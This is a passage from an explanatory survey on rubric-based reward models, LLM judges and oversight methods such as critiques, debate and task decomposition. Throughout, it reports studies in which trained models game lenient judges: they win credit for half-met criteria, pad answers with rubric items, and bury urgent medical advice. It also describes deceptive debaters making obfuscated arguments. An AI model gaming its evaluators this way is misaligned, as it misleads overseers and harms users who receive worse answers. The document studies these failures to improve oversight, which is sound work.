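The judge can instead read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10. That score may reflect that the wrong dose makes the rest of answer A nearly worthless, which fixed weights can't capture in every case. But the developer can't see how the judge weighed the criteria, so a strange score is harder to diagnose.

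### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tried both kinds of reward on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini, rather than experts, wrote the rubrics from reference answers, which served as a substitute for expert guidance. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model during training.

The single-score version did best overall. Its relative improvement over a judge that had no rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

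In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured how much the source of the rubric matters. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written criteria, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
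| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric without a reference answer and a reference answer without a rubric each raised the score by about 8 points. A rubric written from a reference answer raised it by 12, so the rubric format and the expert knowledge each seem to contribute. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones. This suggests that an expert who has supplied a good answer may not need to write the criteria too, at least for the kinds of error HealthBench measures.

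The HealthBench gains may be overstated because GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the test. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would look better than it was. The multiple-choice gain doesn't have this problem.

In a comparison of rubric designs, the score was 37.2% with or without criteria about what to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that such criteria are hard for a model to write because it has to anticipate how answers will go wrong.

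### Agreement in law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 legal and financial tasks, with 19,356 criteria written by 182 experts. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of it, divided by the sum of the positive weights alone. An answer with many faults can therefore score below zero.

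To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and several models mark which criteria each answer from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Evaluator | Average κ with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

The first three are practically equal, so replacing one of the experts with GPT-4.1 or o4-mini would hardly change how often two evaluators agree. These figures don't show that GPT-4.1 is better than an expert, and the experts come out slightly ahead on another measure of agreement. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

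But agreement is weak evidence of how often either evaluator is right. If half of the criteria are met, a κ of 0.589 corresponds to agreement on about 79% of them. Two experts who err independently would agree this often if each were right 88% of the time. They could also agree this often with each right only 68% of the time, if they shared the same mistake on a fifth of the criteria and were each right, independently, on 85% of the rest. A model judge that shared their mistakes would agree with them just as often.

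More experts would at least help settle ordinary disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases it examined, so most disagreements were ties.

The agreement figures also don't measure the quality of the criteria. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria in PRBench as accurate and relevant. This is good evidence about the listed criteria but not that the list is complete, because the experts judged one criterion at a time. Well-informed criteria can also be poor measures. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a model flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a clinical benchmark, for combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. The second figure is so high that the model may have flagged some criteria wrongly.

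Finally, the answers in these tests came from models that hadn't trained against the judge, and training favours answers that the judge overrates.

### Exploiting the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, describes an experiment that separates mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between the judge's score and the panel's must come from how they applied the criteria.

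Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel's majority refused on 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B did so on about 5% of criteria in both subjects. To see how training affected these errors, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had started to credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, were rejected by all three panel models.

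| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, the answers didn't meet most of the newly credited criteria. The most common mistake, in a third of cases, was to credit a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of its parts, as the lenient judge did for answer A. The judges also gave credit for claims the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

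Some of the improvement was real. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved on HealthBench until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The gains that Gunjal and colleagues found with the same judge are therefore probably real in part.

### Rewarding inclusion

Training the medical model with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness had risen by 1.1 points, but its factual correctness had fallen by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

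The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to inclusion and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met for correctness or omission fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, had a similar but smaller imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on correctness or omission.

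Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, so even careful experts will tend to write rubrics with this imbalance. The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, and the researchers trained one model per setup. They suggest giving more weight to faults, adding criteria for specific ones and updating rubrics during training, but they didn't test these changes.

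### When the total is the problem

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage measures how well an answer meets the detailed criteria for its question. Appropriateness measures how well it meets criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

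After training with a weighted sum, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its response to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required not burying the referral in text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, name one extra rubric item and still earn a higher reward.

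Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and doesn't trigger a failure clause, such as one for delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other changes, using averages over three training runs.

| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
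|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
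| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length wasn't the main cause of the loss. The simplest remedy, a single score for the whole rubric, did as well as ProRubric. In science, however, only ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered most of the loss, while a single score and plain grouping didn't help much.

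The table also supports the explanation from the May study. Adding one criterion that told the model to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the asker helped almost as much as grouping did, and combining it with ProRubric helped most. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Still, the result suggests that the omission and the sum each caused part of the harm.

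No trained version matched the untrained model's appropriateness score. The untrained model gave short, cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria, so the lower scores don't mean the trained models were worse in every respect. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum, but they disagreed about whether the untrained model was better than ProRubric's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with each other, and it does worst on complex responses.

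A model trained to imitate the best of six answers, as scored by a rubric, avoided the problem. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The answers it imitated may have come from a stronger model, which would explain part of this result. Choosing among six answers also gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of training steps do. But imitation lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

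### Matching the remedy to the failure

These experiments involve three different failures, and a developer can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Failure | In the bicarbonate example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misapplied a criterion | Half-met criteria earn full credit | A stronger judge disagrees when using the same rubric |
| The total misrepresents quality | Correct arithmetic offsets the wrong dose | Every verdict is right, but the worse answer scores higher |
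| The expert omitted a criterion | Nothing mentions potassium, which bicarbonate can lower | An expert finds a fault that no criterion covers |

The direct remedy for misapplied criteria is a better judge. If a better judge is too expensive to grade every answer, the developer can use it for occasional checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. On difficult medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

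Their remedy is to drop a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Dropping half raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given higher scores, 31.2% and 67.5%, so dropping criteria mainly helps a developer who doesn't know when to stop training.

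The May study offers a way to find the stopping point without a second judge. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities converge. They were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) test such methods by planting known biases in a judge, so that they can identify when a model begins to exploit them.

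If a total score is misleading, the criteria need to be added up differently. In the bicarbonate example, the three criteria that answer B meets all concern the dose, and the other four concern the calculation. If an answer earns a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it, a strict judge gives A 0 and B 0.49. A lenient judge still gives A 0.51, because it wrongly credits A with the whole calculation group. Reliable scores therefore require both a sound way of adding up the criteria and a judge that applies them correctly.

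Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule, a veto, in *ProMedical*. For each safety violation, they subtract a penalty at least as large as the highest reward an answer can otherwise earn. If the judge recognises 780 mEq as unsafe, answer A can't earn enough elsewhere to offset the penalty. Medical professionals checked and corrected the model-written rubrics in batches of 500, and training improved safety compliance by 21.7% on a physician-labelled benchmark. Like strict priority for constraints, a veto depends on reliable checks.

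In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose. They also found that improvements were more stable when they compared answers on each aspect separately before combining the results.

If a rubric doesn't cover a fault, improving the judge or the way scores are totalled won't penalise it, although a judge that gives one overall score may detect it anyway. Several systems from October 2026 try to fill such gaps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training. *Rubricon* (2026) tests criteria on sample answers, adds missing requirements and removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can satisfy. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Xia and colleagues look for missing aspects in overall preferences. All of these rely heavily on models to detect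 what is missing, so gaps that take a physician's knowledge to recognise may remain.

This strengthens the case for reserving some of the experts' time for after training has begun. Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, so a physician may contribute more by reading the trained model's answers than by writing the first rubric. Any physician who read the 10,900-character answer about a baby's fever would notice that the referral was hard to find, and could add a criterion for that before the next run.

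## Model judges and tasks no available evaluator can check

Fixing a faulty rubric always requires a person or a stronger model that can recognise a bad answer. A judge that lacks the knowledge that bicarbonate can lower potassium won't detect that an answer omits a warning about this effect, even if the rubric combines its points sensibly. Developers therefore need to know when a language model is competent to judge, and what to do when neither a model nor anyone they can hire is competent.

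### Grading a question the judge can't answer

Two plausible claims about model judges conflict. One is that a judge can reliably grade only questions it could answer itself. The other is that checking is easier than solving, so a judge can grade work it couldn't have produced.

*No Free Labels* (2025) supports the first claim. It tested judges on 1,200 model answers that people had labelled, and introduced a set of finance questions for the purpose. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and agreed with people much more closely when given a reference answer written by a person.

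Suppose each question has one right answer, and a judge works out its own answer to each question, gets 60% of them right, and rejects any answer that differs from its own.

| How the judge's mistakes relate to the author's | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and never the same wrong answer | 0% | 40% |
| Independent, but the same wrong answer half the time | 20% | 40% |
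| Same questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 0% |

The judge is equally knowledgeable in all three rows, but it is useless in the last row because it approves everything. A model that grades its own answers is probably closer to the last row than the first.

A judge with a reference answer can compare two answers instead of solving the problem itself. It can still treat equivalent expressions as different, or reject a good answer that takes a different approach, as happened with the Chinese indictments. Whoever writes the reference must be able to solve the problem instead, and any mistake in the reference carries over into the judge's verdict.

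### When checking is easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that the author of a chain of deductions has to discover a sequence that leads from the premises to the conclusion, while a judge only has to check the steps. With three plausible moves at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible chains, but a judge has only ten steps to check.

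This works only if the answer shows its steps and the judge can assess each one. A claim about the year a statute came into force has no steps, so the judge has to know the date or look it up, just as the author did.

The evidence on whether models check facts better than they produce them is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers than at producing them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It suggests that the gap between the two abilities may have closed because the training data covered those facts so well, rather than that facts never have such a gap. It also cites work by West and colleagues on a different kind of task, where models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them.

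In difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the advantage that the deduction argument predicts. Three models graded their own solutions step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is encouraging but a weak test, because a judge that approved every step would match the share of steps that were right. The result also doesn't show what share of errors the models missed, and graders of whole proofs did much worse when they had no reference solution.

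The two claims are compatible because they apply to different errors. A judge can find a mistake without knowing the answer if the mistake is visible in the text. For example, a judge that can't calculate a financial ratio can't tell whether the ratio is wrong from the final figure alone, but it can find some errors if the answer includes the working. Asking for the working can therefore make the same judge more competent, unless training teaches the model to write working that is hard to follow.

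Neither the subject of a task nor the use of step-by-step reasoning reliably predicts how well a model will judge it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with experts on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. GPT-4o matched the experts on 84.5% of the items in one legal dataset and 44.5% in the other. Four models were also asked to reason step by step, and this lowered the average accuracy of each by 0.4 to 1.7 points. These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher, but the gap between the two legal datasets is a reason to test judges on each task separately.

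Testing a model judge's accuracy requires experts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five models judged an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, the two judges running on local hardware agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. But no dental hygienist had graded the responses, so all five could have made the same mistakes. Statistical corrections can't remove the need for experts. When a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

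### Ninety-two research proposals

Research proposals are especially hard to judge, because there is no reference answer and the results may take years. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They built the test as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
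2. Ten researchers with between six months' and four years' experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The benchmark kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. It also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with that researcher's preference as the label.

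Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match 77%.

The test has only 92 pairs, so these scores are imprecise. If the pairs were independent, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's result is at the edge of what luck could plausibly produce, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model judges worse than chance. The real range is wider because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

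The labels measure what one confident researcher preferred after talking to a colleague, not whether the research would succeed. The 77% is likewise a rate of agreement, since it measures how often other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and all the researchers are equally accurate and err independently. If they agree with probability A, each is right with probability

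(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.77 this is 87%, and a model that matched 60% of the labels would be correct about 64% of the time. If the researchers overrate the same technique, the labels will contain that mistake and a model will lose points for avoiding it.

In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. One result gives the objection some support. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but no other model improved consistently.

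Some of the models' mistakes also look correctable. The models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but they often did anyway. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

The researchers' own disagreements are harder to remove. About a third came from misreadings, unclear text or ignorance of earlier work, which a conversation can fix. Another 44% came from different views about what would work or how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. On those pairs, a judge may have no error to detect.

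Models do much better when experiments produce a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best human expert's experiments needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5's to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading researcher's published work, but the models mostly failed to pick better questions.

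### Critiques from another model

If evaluators can't detect the errors in an answer, a developer can have a model write a critique that points out possible errors. The evaluators then check whether those errors are real, which is easier than noticing them unaided.

Suppose a lay rater notices a missing liability cap 20% of the time. A critic mentions it in 70% of cases, and the rater, once alerted, confirms it 80% of the time. The rater's detection rate rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 65%. The rater's chance of choosing the sound draft over the polished but defective one in the earlier comparison rises from 44% to 75%.

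In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested model critics on computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. AI recommendations helped less consistently in the more recent study of law students checking debt cases, clearly reducing misses on only one of five requirements.

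A critic can't help with an error it can't detect, and models are often poor at reviewing their own work. When GPT-4o reviewed and revised its labels in the study by Tseng and colleagues, its average accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. The evaluator must also be able to confirm the critic's objection. A lay reader can compare two clauses and see that the cap is gone, but can't confirm that a court would refuse to enforce an exclusion. Rewarding a critic for convincing that reader would teach it to be persuasive, whether or not it was right.

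### Models that argue opposing sides

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the evaluator picks a winner. Each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the evaluator doesn't have to find them alone.

Khan and colleagues reported a large benefit from debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used passages from QuALITY, the dataset on which Wen and colleagues found that a model arguing for its own answer could mislead people. The debaters could read the passage but the judges couldn't. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

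Having opposing sides probably explains part of the contrast with Wen and colleagues, but Khan and colleagues also gave the judges a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. There is no equivalent tool for a debate about which research question matters most, because neither side can settle the point by quoting a text.

Discussion without assigned sides has similar limits. Tseng and colleagues had three models exchange labels and reasons for up to two rounds. Accuracy improved, and by the end the models agreed almost perfectly, but they got some items wrong that one of them had labelled correctly at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when wrong, and the other two sometimes abandoned correct answers. If all three started with a wrong label, discussion was unlikely to produce the right one.

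Among the human researchers in *TASTE*, agreement on strongly confident judgements rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons. Agreement over all judgements fell from 53% to 49%, so it isn't clear that discussion alone helped much.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that its opponent knows a step must be wrong but can't locate it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. The evaluator then has to choose between a detailed argument and an objection that can't identify the error.

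### Splitting the task into parts

Splitting a task gives each evaluator a question they can answer. For a research proposal, a program can confirm that the cited papers exist, an engineer can estimate the computing cost, and a statistician can judge whether the experiment could distinguish the two hypotheses.

The strongest recent result comes from mathematics, where using small steps and formal checks made FaithSieve about nine percentage points better at locating a proof's first error. This method suits proofs because a proof is sound if every step is, whereas a proposal can pass every separate check and still not be worth doing. The comparisons by Sherburn and by Hall and Myers suggest that models are already strong at the parts of a proposal that are easiest to separate, and checking only those parts leaves the choice of question unchecked.

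Small error rates also accumulate. If a checker wrongly faults 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will fault 64% of sound 20-step arguments. Requiring a second checker to confirm each objection would reduce this to about 5%, but it would let more real errors through, because both checkers would have to notice each one.

### Giving no feedback

A developer can also leave out the prompts that its evaluators can't judge. One possible rule is to withhold feedback when raters detect too few defects for their votes to favour the sound answer. In the earlier example of the two drafts, that meant fewer than 29% of defects.

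*TASTE* provides some evidence that selecting labels makes them more consistent. Among strongly confident judgements of proposals written for different questions, keeping only those at least two points apart raised agreement from 64% to 79% but left only about a sixth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues were building a test and didn't train a model on the selected labels, so the benefit for training is unknown.

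This policy depends on knowing where the evaluators are incompetent, and their confidence can be an unreliable guide to that. *The Future of Facts* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could partly predict whether their own answers were right. But if the 12 experts who all accepted the wrong account of meiosis were sure of themselves, a rule based on confidence would keep their labels.

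A model's behaviour on a task can change even when developers withhold feedback on that task. Mehta and Chen trained a model only on questions about documents, and it also broke more rules in office work, so developers still have to inspect the tasks they leave out of training.

### Whether bad feedback is worse than none

The obvious objection to withholding feedback is that it leaves models untrained where judgement matters most. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for giving AI systems the research tasks whose results are numerical and easy to verify, but accepts that people must still decide which numbers are worth improving. A model trained only on such tasks could become excellent at raising a score without getting any better at recognising when it is the wrong score to raise.

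The results on research ability fit this concern, since the models were strongest where experiments returned a score. But the results don't show that a lack of feedback made the models weaker at choosing questions. Choosing a question may be harder, and the experts' disagreements left less of a settled standard to learn.

The reply is that bad feedback can be worse than none, and a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) helps to show when this is true. A verifier scores N answers and selects the one with the highest score. If the verifier's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected improvement is

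ρ × (improvement from a perfect verifier)

With 4,096 answers and ρ = 0.5, the simulated verifier achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's improvement. By the same formula, a correlation of zero gives no improvement, and a correlation of −0.2 makes the selected answer worse than average by a fifth of what a perfect verifier would gain. Poor feedback is therefore still useful for selection if its correlation with quality is even slightly positive, but it does harm if the correlation is negative, as with raters who prefer the polished draft without a cap.

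Training is riskier than selection because it changes the answers, and the correlation can fall as the model learns to produce what the evaluator overrates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which the score from a learned reward model kept rising while true quality peaked and then declined. Feedback that helps early in training can therefore do harm later. This is a reason to use weak feedback sparingly, for example to choose among a few answers or in a short training run with audits, rather than always discard it.

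A developer also shouldn't discard feedback merely because experts disagree. Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed on only 53% of their comparisons. Under the same assumptions as before, each could still be right 62% of the time, although the plausible range is from no better than chance to about 70%. Combining several such opinions would give a useful signal if the researchers' errors really are independent, but it would strengthen any bias they share.

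The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a rule that limits feedback to tasks a program can check, but not a reason to use feedback that favours the wrong answer. To find out whether feedback does favour the wrong answer, a developer can plant flaws in otherwise good proposals, such as a control group that can't rule out the obvious alternative explanation, and see whether evaluators choose the sound version more than half the time. This test covers only flaws that somebody knows how to plant. For other flaws, there is no good estimate of whether feedback would help or harm, so the safer course is to leave the final decision with people and not to treat their approval as proof that the answer is right.
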